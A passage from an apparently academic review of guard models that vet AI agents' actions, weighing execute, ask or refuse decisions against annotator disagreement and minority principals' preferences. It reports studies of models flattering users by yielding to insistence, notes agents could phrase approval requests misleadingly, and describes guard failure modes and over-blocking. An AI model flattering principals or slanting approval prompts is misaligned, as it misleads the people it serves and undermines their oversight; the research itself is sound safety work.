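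Asking annotators how sure they are gives some of the missing information. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five annotators label each of 225 sentence pairs and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.39 when all five agreed and still 4.67 when they split three to two, so people can disagree without feeling much doubt. That doesn't prove a conflict of values, because each person may be confident about a different interpretation.

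A more direct approach is to add the missing information and ask again. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) measured individual raters' uncertainty separately from disagreement between raters. For online comments, adding context reduced uncertainty by 25.7% among the most ambiguous tenth, and guidelines written after deliberation reduced disagreement by 11.2% among the most disputed tenth. But more context can also increase disagreement. Adding it to every comment raised disagreement by 3.5%. When Riedler and colleagues replaced the first sentence of each pair with the photograph it described, disagreement rose for 85 pairs and fell for 63.

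A vetting model could use this approach before it escalates a decision. For Project Sync, it could predict people's judgments about moving the meeting twice, once with two attendees and once with thirty. If nearly everyone would accept moving the smaller meeting and reject moving the larger one, the agent should check the attendee list. If people would be divided in both cases, checking the list won't resolve the disagreement, and the agent has a better reason to ask the principal.

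## Agent guards that ask or learn from the principal

To check with the principal, a vetting model needs to be able to return "ask" as well as "yes" and "no". *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) presents a small language model that reads each action before the agent carries it out and returns "execute", "ask" or "refuse", with a reason. When it returns "ask", it also writes the question for the principal.

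Some evidence supports having a separate model decide when to ask the user. Pochampally gave ten models the same 48 scenarios in two forms. In one, the models judged a proposed action. In the other, they did the task themselves with simulated tools and could stop to ask the user. Every model asked less often when it was doing the task, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two forms differed in several ways, so the cause isn't clear, but the results suggest that an agent may not stop itself at the point where it would tell another agent to stop.

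### Execute, ask or refuse

Safety Sentry's input has five parts: the principal's task, the type of application, the agent's earlier steps and their results, the proposed action, and an optional profile of the principal. The profile is a few first-person sentences about what the agent may do. In one example, an agent proposes a public link to a customer document, with no password and no expiry date. One principal's profile requires both for that document, and the guard returns "ask". Another's allows links to it without a password because the document is already cleared for outside readers, and the guard returns "execute". The guard gives each decision a probability of about 98%.

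The model produces a probability for each decision: *p_E* for "execute", *p_A* for "ask" and *p_R* for "refuse". If *p_R* is the highest, the guard refuses. Otherwise it ignores *p_R* and calculates

*q_E* = *p_E* / (*p_E* + *p_A*)

The guard allows the action if *q_E* is at least a threshold *τ* and asks if it is lower. Suppose the probabilities are 0.60 for "execute", 0.30 for "ask" and 0.10 for "refuse", so *q_E* is 0.67. The guard then allows the action if the threshold is 0.5 and asks if it is 0.7. A developer can therefore make the guard more or less cautious without retraining it, but no threshold can overturn a refusal. The threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a customer-support ticketing system.

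The rule has a gap, because it ignores *p_R* whenever another decision is more probable. If the model assigns 50% to "execute", 45% to "refuse" and 5% to "ask", *q_E* is 0.91 and the action goes ahead at any of the thresholds above. Such cases may be rare, since the probabilities in the published examples are mostly close to 0 or 1. A developer could close the gap by making the guard ask whenever *p_R* exceeds some limit.

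Chen and his co-authors trained and tested the guard on 9,203 labeled steps. About half came from agents working in eight real workplace applications filled with invented data, and the rest came from five public benchmarks. These are the results on 1,436 test steps, with the four most accurate general-purpose models for comparison:

| Model | Accuracy | Asked when it should have executed | Executed when it should have asked |
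|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.02% | 5.05% | 4.96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.70% | 13.52% | 14.75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.49% | 7.41% | 28.69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.96% | 8.70% | 29.51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.06% | 16.48% | 16.39% |

The team picked the threshold for these results (0.68) using the test data. This would normally be a concern, but a threshold chosen on separate data gave almost the same accuracy.

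The comparison with general-purpose models is less fair, because Safety Sentry was trained on 7,767 steps labeled under the same detailed rules as the test, while the other models received a short summary of those rules. On 198 steps from an email service excluded from training, Safety Sentry's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 shrank from 18 points to less than 5 (85.4% against 80.8%). Safety Sentry also asked unnecessarily 16.5% of the time, compared with 11.5% for Opus.

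### Where the "ask" labels come from

Two language models labeled every step using a list of 14 patterns. The authors settled the models' disagreements and checked the whole test set, for which they report 92% human agreement. They didn't ask a group of people how they would want an agent to behave, so the "ask" class doesn't record human disagreement.

A step gets the label "ask" if a crucial detail is missing, the authority for it is unclear, its effect is serious and irreversible, its target could be any of several objects, or it relies on something the agent hasn't checked. These are mostly gaps in information or permission. Moving Project Sync would probably qualify, because the rules call for a pause when a small request turns into a larger action. The label would be the same whether one person in ten objected to the move or nine in ten did.

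Disagreement between the two labeling models would be a poor substitute for human votes. In Pochampally's benchmark, agreement among the ten models' usual answers was 0.789 on actions that split the three annotators and 0.788 on those they judged unanimously, so it didn't indicate which actions people found difficult. The models were also much stricter than people about unrequested actions. When the principal asked for something narrower, the rate at which the models went ahead fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, compared with 28 points for the annotators' votes.

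A published error from the email service shows how a single label can hide disagreement. A user in a communications team asks for a long-term archive of all-staff messages, which would forward them to an outside vendor. Safety Sentry gave "ask" a probability of 98%, but the correct label is "refuse" because the rules forbid permanent forwarding of internal mail to an outside address, whatever the stated purpose. Some people would surely prefer the agent to check whether the company has a contract with the vendor, but the scoring counts "ask" as a mistake.

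### How often people agree about an agent's actions

Some benchmarks of agent actions use human labels but keep only one per action. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) contains 324 actions by computer-use agents, each with a single human label of "allowed", "unrelated" or "unsafe". The best guard matched 79.9% of the labels, and some of its misses may be on actions whose labels people would dispute. *AURA-Eval* (2026) used three annotators per sample, then dropped three samples because several labels for the agent's action were defensible. Dropping them is reasonable for a test that needs one right answer, but those samples are the ones needed to model contested actions.

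DelegationBench keeps the individual votes of its three annotators. Pairs of annotators chose the same one of four responses on 63% to 69% of the actions, and agreed on whether the agent should act at all on 74% to 80%. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.437 for the four responses and 0.543 for acting or not acting. Models were less accurate on actions where the annotators disagreed. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the most accurate of the ten, matched the majority label on 83.5% of the unanimous actions and 62.0% of the split ones.

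A much larger group judged the same actions in a simulation. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and seven went beyond them. Participants used one of three permission systems. In two of the groups, all 78 participants had to approve or deny each of the seven unrequested actions. Combining those groups gives these approval rates:

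| Unrequested action | Share who approved |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 86% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 44% |
| Read private messages | 40% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 38% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 36% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 36% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 26% |

Based on these votes, two randomly chosen participants would agree 57% of the time on average, or 54% without the airport call. Krippendorff's alpha is only about 0.12, partly because all seven actions were unrequested. In the group that had to approve everything, participants let through 94% of the necessary actions, and including those would raise alpha to roughly 0.4.

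The participants had no money or messages at stake, so they might decide differently in real life. Even so, at least a quarter of them were in the minority on six of the seven ordinary actions, so a guard that followed the majority would often go against its own principal.

People also go against their own stated preferences. Participants in the third group said beforehand how they wanted the assistant to handle some example actions, then wrote standing rules for it. The assistant asked 56 times for permission to do something the same person had said it should never do, and participants approved 24 of those requests. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the details, and others may have approved without much thought. Either way, a guard that predicted decisions from stated preferences would have been wrong in those 24 cases.

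### Learning what a principal will share

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each person's data-sharing decisions from their earlier ones. They recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with which tool. For example, a participant might decide whether a tax program could have their Social Security number. The four possible answers were "always share", "share but ask next time", "don't share but ask next time" and "never share".

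Their system combines two methods. In the first, the language model o3-mini reads a description of the person, including their age, education and attitude to privacy, along with their past decisions, and predicts the next one. The second is collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products based on what similar customers bought. It builds a network that links people to the requests they have answered, then learns an embedding for each person and each request by repeatedly averaging over their neighbors in the network. The score for person *u* and request *i* is the dot product of their two embeddings:

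*s_ui* = *e_u* · *e_i*

Similar people get similar predictions, as with the annotator embeddings in jury learning. The combined system adds the most confident predictions, which cover 35% of requests, to o3-mini's prompt as recommendations.

The combination of o3-mini and collaborative filtering predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, compared with 84.4% for o3-mini without the recommendations and 83.3% for collaborative filtering alone. Other people's decisions added less than a percentage point of accuracy. They helped more with avoiding the worst error, sharing data that the person wanted to keep private. The system made this error on 15.2% of the "never share" decisions, down from 17.9% without the recommendations.

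Without any past decisions, accuracy was 66.9%. A program that always shared would have scored higher, because 69.3% of the decisions in the dataset were permissions, though it would have violated every refusal. Adding the person's decisions on one to four past queries raised accuracy by 10.8 points, to 77.7%. This gain fits the evidence from text ratings that past judgments predict a person's opinion much better than demographics do. But a query often involves several pieces of data, and the average participant supplied about 42 usable decisions on at most 20 queries, so four queries could easily provide eight or more examples of a person's decisions.

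The system reached 94.4% accuracy when it answered only if it was confident, a form of selective prediction. Those answers covered 25.9% of requests, and the principal would have to decide the rest.

A bigger limitation is that Wu and colleagues trained and tested the system only on "always" and "never" answers, which made up 44.5% of the total on average. In the rest, participants wanted the assistant to ask again. Leaving those answers out gives the model a clear yes-or-no target, but the 85.1% then applies only to requests that people were willing to settle permanently. The study doesn't test whether the system can recognize when a principal wants to be asked, and people seem to want that often. When Yan let participants choose between "allow", "ask" and "never" for broad types of action, they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules.

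Past decisions can also be mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. A system that learns from those decisions would keep sharing data the tool doesn't need, and its predictions would count as correct.

### What happens to an unusual principal

Neither paper reports error rates for people whose preferences differ from most other people's. Their designs suggest different problems.

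Safety Sentry doesn't compare the principal with other people, which helps principals with rare views. Even if 60% of annotators would object to the principal moving a work call because of the Sabbath, a sentence in the profile that lets the agent move work calls away from Friday evenings could be enough for the guard to return "execute".

Someone has to write that sentence, though, and it has to be fairly exact. A language model wrote the profiles in the study, and they name particular files, people and amounts. On 100 steps where the profile mattered, accuracy was 87% with the original profiles, 84% when the team removed some of those details, and 81% when it added outdated or contradictory permissions. A principal's real preferences would probably be vaguer and change over time.

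The labeling rules also prevent a profile from overturning a refusal or making up for missing authority, though it can move a borderline action between "execute" and "ask". This protects the principal from an attacker who plants a false approval in the profile, and few people would want an exception for stealing passwords. But it also means that the team's judgment overrides the principal's on those actions. If the archive user's company does have a contract with the vendor, for example, saying so in the profile wouldn't help.

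Chen and colleagues tested whether the guard takes profiles into account, using pairs of identical steps in which adding a profile changes the correct decision. Safety Sentry was right on 88.4% of the steps without a profile and 87.0% of those with one, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. These percentages all match counts out of 69, so the test may have been small. On all 296 test steps with a profile, Safety Sentry asked unnecessarily 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.1% on steps without one. The two sets contain different steps, so the profiles may not fully explain the difference. In one published error, a cautious profile restricted which chat channels an intern could join, and the guard asked for permission to open an ordinary direct message to her.

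The team also reports accuracy separately for cautious, permissive and adversarial profiles. The researchers chose these types in advance, so the breakdown doesn't show how the guard would treat a real person who is strict about one thing and relaxed about another.

The data-permission study does include real people, and some were much harder to predict than others. Average accuracy was 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth of users and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. Chance explains part of the gap. If the system were equally accurate for everyone and each person had 42 independent decisions, we would still expect these averages to be about 93% and 77%. The rest of the gap probably reflects real differences between people.

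Wu and colleagues link poor predictions to having fewer past decisions and to inconsistency between areas of life. The system was right only 49% of the time for one user, who was generally willing to share data about travel, health and the home but tended to refuse for finance, shopping and social life. An inconsistent user isn't necessarily unusual, since many people guard their bank details more closely than their travel plans. Someone who refuses everything would be unusual but easy to predict after a few decisions.

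Collaborative filtering is the method most likely to serve an unusual principal badly. Its recommendations were right 99.5% of the time for the best-predicted users and 89.5% for the worst-predicted. o3-mini tended to follow a recommendation even when it was wrong. A principal with few like-minded people in the data would presumably get more wrong recommendations, and the system would then treat that principal like the majority.

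Accuracy was also lowest for some of the data that people disagreed about most. It was 100% for hobbies and fitness goals, which nearly everyone was willing to share, but 71.4% for driver's license numbers, on which people split roughly 60/40, and 59.1% for payment details. Some of these figures may come from very few decisions, but the pattern is a problem for a guard whose main value is handling contested requests.

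The study also excluded anyone who answered "always" or "never" in fewer than five scenarios. Its results therefore omit the people who most wanted to decide case by case, one kind of unusual principal that a guard would need to recognize.

We could test this directly by scoring the system, for each request, only on the people who decided against the majority. Wu and colleagues have released their data and code, so the test wouldn't require recruiting anyone new.

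## How a blocking decision changes for a principal in the minority

Even an accurate vetting model needs a rule for turning its predictions into decisions. Suppose it predicts that 35% of people would accept an action. If the annotators resemble the people who will use the agent, a randomly drawn principal has a 35% chance of accepting it. For a known person, 35% is only a starting estimate, which the model should adjust as it learns about that person.

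A 35% acceptance rate does not mean there is a 35% chance that the action is right. If a popular television series made reading a partner's messages seem normal, acceptance could double without the action becoming any more right.

The two are easy to confuse because research on moral uncertainty, which asks how to act when unsure which moral view is correct, uses a formula that looks much like an average of votes:

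*W*(*a*) = Σ *C*(*t*) *W_t*(*a*)

Here *W_t*(*a*) is how good action *a* is according to moral theory *t*, and *C*(*t*) is the decision-maker's credence, or confidence, that the theory is correct. *Computer Says I Don’t Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021) replaced the credence with the share of the population that holds the theory. Shares also add up to 1, so the arithmetic still works, but the result now describes what a population prefers rather than anyone's confidence about what is right. As Chen and colleagues note, moral uncertainty concerns competing views within one agent and doesn't directly address public disagreement. Philosophers discuss disagreement between people under "peer disagreement", which concerns how far another person's contrary judgment should change one's own. Someone could reasonably take 65 objections as evidence that an action is wrong, but the strength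 of that evidence would depend on how informed and independent the objectors were.

Popular support can also be a poor guide to a particular case. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) describes a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that might save many more people if a military blockade continues. The robot can't reliably predict how long the blockade will last, so the paper argues that it should give less weight to calculating consequences, even if most people favor that approach in general. Annotators who read a one-line description of an agent's action may also lack the details that matter.

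Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, thinks that predicting what representative people would think is a poor way to justify a moral verdict. A vetting model can justify its verdict better if it uses people's judgments to estimate what this particular principal would accept.

### Block, ask or allow

Let *p* be the chance that this principal would accept the action on reflection. Suppose that allowing an action the principal rejects costs 4, blocking one they accept costs 1, and interrupting them with a question costs 0.3. These numbers are invented, and they measure mistakes against the principal's own judgment. Assume for now that the principal answers carefully and that the action affects nobody else. The expected costs are:

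- **Allow:** 4(1 − *p*)
- **Block:** *p*
- **Ask:** 0.3

The model should block when *p* is below 0.3, because blocking then has a lower expected loss than asking. It should allow when *p* is above 0.925, because the expected loss from allowing, 4(1 − *p*), is then below 0.3. Between these thresholds, it should ask. If the loss from asking were above 0.8, the model would never ask, because either allowing or blocking would always have a lower expected loss.

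*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derived a rule of this form for LookOut, an assistant that read email in Microsoft Outlook and offered to schedule meetings. Depending on how likely the user was to want help, LookOut did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. It estimated this probability for each user and could refine it by watching how they handled their email. Users could also set the two thresholds themselves or specify how bad each outcome would be.

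### Three rules on the same four actions

Suppose 10% of annotators keep the Sabbath and the principal is one of them. The table applies the thresholds to four invented actions. The majority-label rule allows an action if most annotators accept it and otherwise blocks it.

| Action | Acceptance, majority / minority | Majority label | Pooled distribution | Estimate for this principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
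| Send the principal's medical records to the whole office | 3% / 3% | Block | Block (0.03) | Block (0.03) |
| Decline a Saturday work event | 30% / 80% | Block | Ask (0.35) | Ask (0.80) |
| Switch off the principal's phone every Friday evening | 5% / 90% | Block | Block (0.135) | Ask (0.90) |
| Accept a Saturday lunch invitation | 100% / 40% | Allow | Allow (0.94) | Ask (0.40) |

Keeping the vote shares helps with the work event, since the pooled figure is high enough to prompt a question. It doesn't help with the phone, which 90% of the minority would want switched off. With the lunch invitation, the agent makes the opposite error and accepts something this principal will probably reject. Better training can't fix either error because the pooled predictions are already exact. As with the two 70/30 actions in the discussion of jury learning, the pooled figure doesn't show who objects.

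The size of the minority matters as much as how strongly its members agree. If a minority unanimously accepts an action that everyone else rejects, the pooled rule triggers a question only if the minority makes up at least 30% of annotators. If it unanimously rejects an action that everyone else accepts, 7.5% is enough to trigger a question. Soft labels alone therefore don't protect small minorities in either case.

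A developer who looks only at average costs might miss the problem. Blocking the phone action has an average cost of 0.135 per principal, less than the 0.30 for asking everyone. But the expected cost is 0.05 for a principal in the majority and 0.90 for one in the minority. For the lunch invitation, the figures are 0 and 2.40. If the model could tell the two groups apart, it would ask only the minority about these two actions, and a minority principal's expected cost would fall to 0.30 for each action.

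Asking can be worthwhile even when it's uncertain which group the principal belongs to. If *w* is the chance that they belong to the minority, their chance of accepting the phone action is 0.05 + 0.85*w*, and asking becomes worthwhile once *w* reaches about 29%. For the lunch invitation, the threshold is 12.5%, barely above the starting value of 10%. If the principal has approved declining one Saturday work event, *w* rises to 23% by Bayes' rule, which is enough for the model to ask about lunch but not about the phone.

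If the model blocks the phone action every Friday, it also never learns that the principal wanted it. When the same action comes up repeatedly and one answer settles it, asking once has a loss of 0.3, while blocking it three times has an expected loss of 0.405, even by the pooled figure. A developer who takes future occasions into account would therefore have the model ask. For a single decision, only the average estimate of *p* affects the expected loss, but over repeated decisions the uncertainty of that estimate matters too, because an answer is more informative when the estimate is very uncertain.

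### What depends on the costs

In general, the model should block an action when the estimated probability that the principal finds it acceptable is below (cost of asking / cost of a wrong block), and allow it when that probability is above 1 − (cost of asking / cost of a wrong approval). The table changes one cost at a time. In the last two columns, the first decision uses the pooled figure and the second uses the estimate for a minority principal.

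| Change | Block below | Allow above | Phone | Lunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.925 | Block / ask | Allow / ask |
| Asking costs 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.975 | Ask / ask | Ask / ask |
| Asking costs 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.85 | Block / allow | Allow / block |
| A wrong block costs 3 | 0.10 | 0.925 | Ask / ask | Allow / ask |
| A wrong approval costs 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Block / allow | Allow / ask |
| A wrong approval costs 40 | 0.30 | 0.9925 | Block / ask | Ask / ask |

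When the penalty for asking is low enough, the pooled figure is adequate for both actions because the model asks everyone. When the penalty is high, knowing the principal matters most, and the two estimates lead to opposite decisions. A larger penalty for wrong approvals raises the threshold for allowing an action but doesn't change the threshold for blocking one. The risk of a serious mistake is therefore a reason to ask more often, but it doesn't justify blocking an action the model could ask the principal about.

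A wrong block can also harm some people more than others. For someone who keeps the Sabbath, leaving the phone on may be much worse than an inconvenience. If a wrong block harms the minority about three times as much as it harms everyone else, the expected harm of blocking exceeds 0.3 even with pooled shares, and the model should ask. Szabo and Modgil call an outcome "fanatical" when a theory that few people support has an outsized effect because it assigns very high stakes. This is a serious worry if a small group can dictate a decision for everyone, but it matters much less here because the minority's high stakes only lead the model to ask a question.

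### Averaging classes of people, or finding the principal's class

A latent-class model can identify a minority without people reporting which groups they belong to. It clusters people whose choices suggest similar priorities and estimates each cluster's size and preferences at the same time.

Martinho and colleagues fitted one to choices by 99 Dutch car commuters. Each considered 16 transport plans that changed vehicle tax, travel time, serious injuries and deaths, and accepted or rejected each plan. The model found three classes. About 65% wanted improvements in everything, especially fewer injuries, 22% cared mostly about shorter journeys, and 14% cared only about lower taxes. The researchers then scored each plan by adding up its value to each class, weighted by the class's share:

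*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*t*) *V_t*(*a*)

They imagined one AI system that chose policies with this formula and another that used a single set of preferences for everyone. Both systems ranked the 16 plans in the same order. On 5,000 random pairs of new plans, the systems disagreed on 85 (1.7%). The largest class had most of the influence. For example, one plan made roads safer but raised taxes and lengthened journeys, while another did the reverse. Both smaller classes preferred the second plan, but the formula scored the first at 1.88 and the second at 0.48.

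Overruling about a third of the people may be defensible for a road network, because everyone has to use the same roads, but principals don't have to share a calendar policy. A vetting model is more useful if it estimates which class the principal belongs to from their past choices, as in the Sabbath example. Martinho and colleagues didn't do this because their goal was to choose policies for a whole society.

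The model can still miss a small minority, depending on how many classes the researchers choose. Martinho and colleagues used three because more would have been hard to interpret, although the statistical criterion they consulted favored at least four. They recommend criteria that penalize extra classes to keep models simple. With 99 participants, a 10% minority is about ten people, and giving them their own class may not improve the fit enough to justify it. They would then appear in the model as slightly unusual members of a larger class.

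### When the action affects other people

So far, only the principal's judgment has counted. In the Friday evening work call example from the discussion of jury learning, moving the call might also affect four colleagues. The principal is certain to approve, so blocking the move would cause a loss of 1. If each colleague who minds loses 0.5, and three-quarters of people in their position would mind, the expected harm to them is 4 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.5. That is more than the loss from blocking, and asking the principal wouldn't reduce it, because the principal can't consent for the colleagues. If only a quarter would mind, the expected harm would be 0.5 and the agent could move the call.

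The 0.5 is the developer's moral choice about how much a colleague's evening counts relative to the principal's, and more annotation can't determine it. But messaging the colleagues can replace the prediction that three-quarters would mind with their actual answers, and may help find a time that suits everyone.

Annotators may disagree about how they would want an assistant to handle their own affairs, or about what a principal may impose on others. The first kind of disagreement is a reason to ask the principal, and the second is a reason to consult the people affected. A single acceptability rating can't distinguish them, so a developer could instead ask annotators two questions: "Would you want your assistant to do this for you?" and "Would you mind if someone else's assistant did this to you?" If annotators are divided on the first question but hardly any would mind the action being done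 to them, the agent should ask the principal. If nearly all would want the action done for them but many would mind it being done to them, the agent should check with the people affected.

Being affected by a decision doesn't always give someone a say in it. A host may be disappointed when the principal declines an invitation, and relatives may dislike how the principal spends Saturdays, but neither has a right to decide. The case for consulting people is strongest when the action uses their time, money or private information, or puts them at risk. When the agent can't consult them, because there are too many or because asking would reveal a secret, the best substitute is the predicted judgments of people in their position. Fleisig and colleagues point out that a model's decisions affect some people more than others, and that averaging over all annotators can obscure the views of those most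 affected.

A vetting model first has to recognize that an action affects others. Yan built a system that labels an agent's tools by whether they affect only the user's environment or also other people, money or the physical world. On 100 tools it hadn't seen, a language model matched the consensus label of three annotators 86.9% of the time. But the system's labels are based only on a tool's general description, not the details of each use, so it would give the same label to moving a private reminder and moving a thirty-person meeting.

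### Views that deserve no weight

If an agent decides what to block using only its estimate of what this principal finds acceptable, it could help a principal who sees nothing wrong with reading an employee's private messages. Counting harm to others deals with much of this problem, because the employee's objection then matters however sure the principal is. But a principal might approve of moving all their retirement savings into one cryptocurrency, and some developers would want a limit there too, even though the risk falls mainly on the principal.

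Fleisig and colleagues observe that annotation projects usually leave the limits of acceptable disagreement implicit, which makes them hard to challenge even when they are unfair. They recommend stating the limits before collecting labels. They also recommend deciding whose knowledge a question needs, since medical tasks need medically trained annotators but a community's norms are a matter for all its members. The developer of a vetting model could therefore rely on experts to judge whether two drugs are dangerous together, and on the principal to decide whether to accept a lunch invitation.

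The limits should depend on what an action does, not on how few people accept it. A rule that ignores any view held by less than 5% of annotators would discard the shared view of a group that makes up 4% of them, just as it would discard careless answers from 4%. To remove careless annotators without removing unusual ones, Fleisig and colleagues suggest repeating questions to check whether a person answers consistently. They also mention control questions on which no one could reasonably disagree.

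Careless answers matter more near the upper threshold. If one answer in ten were careless, the model would still block an action that everyone rejects, but it would ask about an action that everyone accepts, because 90% acceptance is below the 92.5% threshold.

Someone still has to set the limits, and that gives them power over every principal. Lazar warns that companies that shape the agents through which people use technology would in effect govern those people. One way to reduce this power is to limit what the agent does and leave the person free to act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that reviews a coding agent's actions and is designed never to approve some of them, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to take such an action anyway can leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Publishing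 the limits would also let people object to them.

### Principals who approve everything

The decision rule assumes that people think before answering a question, but they often approve requests without much thought. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a stronger test, the company replaced one prompt in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after at least 50 prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was making the case for the check.

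Tiredness can be added to the rule. If a principal approves a share *f* of the actions that they would reject on reflection, asking costs

0.3 + 4*f*(1 − *p*)

When *f* is 20%, the model should ask only if *p* is between about 0.61 and 0.91. It still asks about the phone, but it now blocks the lunch invitation for a minority principal. It also blocks the Saturday work event if it uses the pooled figure of 0.35. If *f* exceeds 62.5%, asking is never the best choice. The testers' figure was 86%, so by this calculation a guard shouldn't rely on people that inattentive.

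Many people turn off approval prompts when they get too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they may have little or no control over.

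Asking people for approval less often may not make them more careful. In Yan's study, participants who wrote standing rules received 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for those who had to approve every action. Yet they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because participants' own rules determined which prompts they saw.

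The subject of the question may matter more. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge because it shows what the agent is trying to achieve. An agent could therefore ask once, before it starts, whether to keep Saturdays free, instead of asking about each invitation.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. They advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach instead of a single action, so that a principal would not have to refuse several versions of the same idea.

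### Flattering the principal

A model that learns to predict one person's approval might also learn to tell that person what they want to hear. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) tested how two chat models responded when a user stated a debatable view and then kept insisting on it without giving new reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user's view in 73% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of 100. Only 18% of Claude's revisions and 11% of GPT-4o's were based on a new argument or consideration. The models shifted most readily on personal and professional matters, which make up much of an assistant's work. Both models are now old, and the researchers wrote the conversations as a stress test, so the rates may not apply to ordinary use of current models.

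If the principal insists on switching off their own phone, that is excellent evidence about what they accept, so *p* should rise, and following their wishes isn't flattery. But their insistence isn't evidence of whether four colleagues would mind a late change to a call. A vetting model should therefore keep separate estimates for the principal and for the people affected, and pressure from the principal should change only the first.

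Flattery could also enter through the wording of questions. An agent rewarded for winning approval may learn to write "resolve a scheduling conflict" instead of "move a call with four people at short notice". In Yan's study, the prompts described each action without recommending approval. A developer could enforce this by using a separate system to write the questions and not rewarding that system for approvals.

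Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that AI systems should make disagreement visible instead of smoothing it over. How a system does this matters for a principal in the minority, because Chen's experiment showed that merely learning that most people disagree can make someone change their verdict or lose confidence. Telling a principal that "most people would object" could therefore push them out of a considered view about their own life. A specific fact, such as "two of the four colleagues have children to collect at that time", gives them a reason to weigh. Vishwarupe and colleagues also acknowledge that deciding what counts as a good reason reflects the judge's own standards. A system that accepted only research evidence as a reason could mistake a sincere religious commitment for stubbornness.

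### What the model has to know about the principal

An estimate for this principal requires information about them, some of which may be sensitive. A record that someone declines Saturday events and switches off their phone on Friday evenings strongly suggests their religion, even if the model never stores a label for it. Similarly, if only likely members of the minority get questions about Saturday lunch, anyone who reads the model's logs can infer who they are.

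The principal can often give the model enough information without revealing the reason behind it. "Don't arrange anything between Friday evening and Saturday night" is enough to decide on the lunch invitation, whether the principal is religious or plays in a band. Lazar suggests that agents based on language models could learn people's values by talking with them openly instead of collecting data on their behavior. He also argues that an agent running locally, fully under its user's control, would reduce people's dependence on large companies. A conversation can still produce a revealing record, so it matters where the agent keeps it and who can read it.

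A developer who wants 20 judgments per action from a group that makes up 10% of the population needs about 200 randomly chosen annotators or has to ask the same few people to do far more work. Fleisig and colleagues warn that this can unduly burden minority groups, especially if the resulting system doesn't serve them better.

A developer could avoid profiles by asking every principal about both the phone and the lunch invitation. That protects privacy, but 90% of principals would answer questions whose answers the pooled figure already predicts almost perfectly. Lazar notes that requiring authorization before an agent acts loses much of the benefit of automation. It would also make people more likely to approve without reading, which puts minority principals at the most risk. A reasonable compromise is to let principals choose between stating a few rules in advance and answering more questions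 later.
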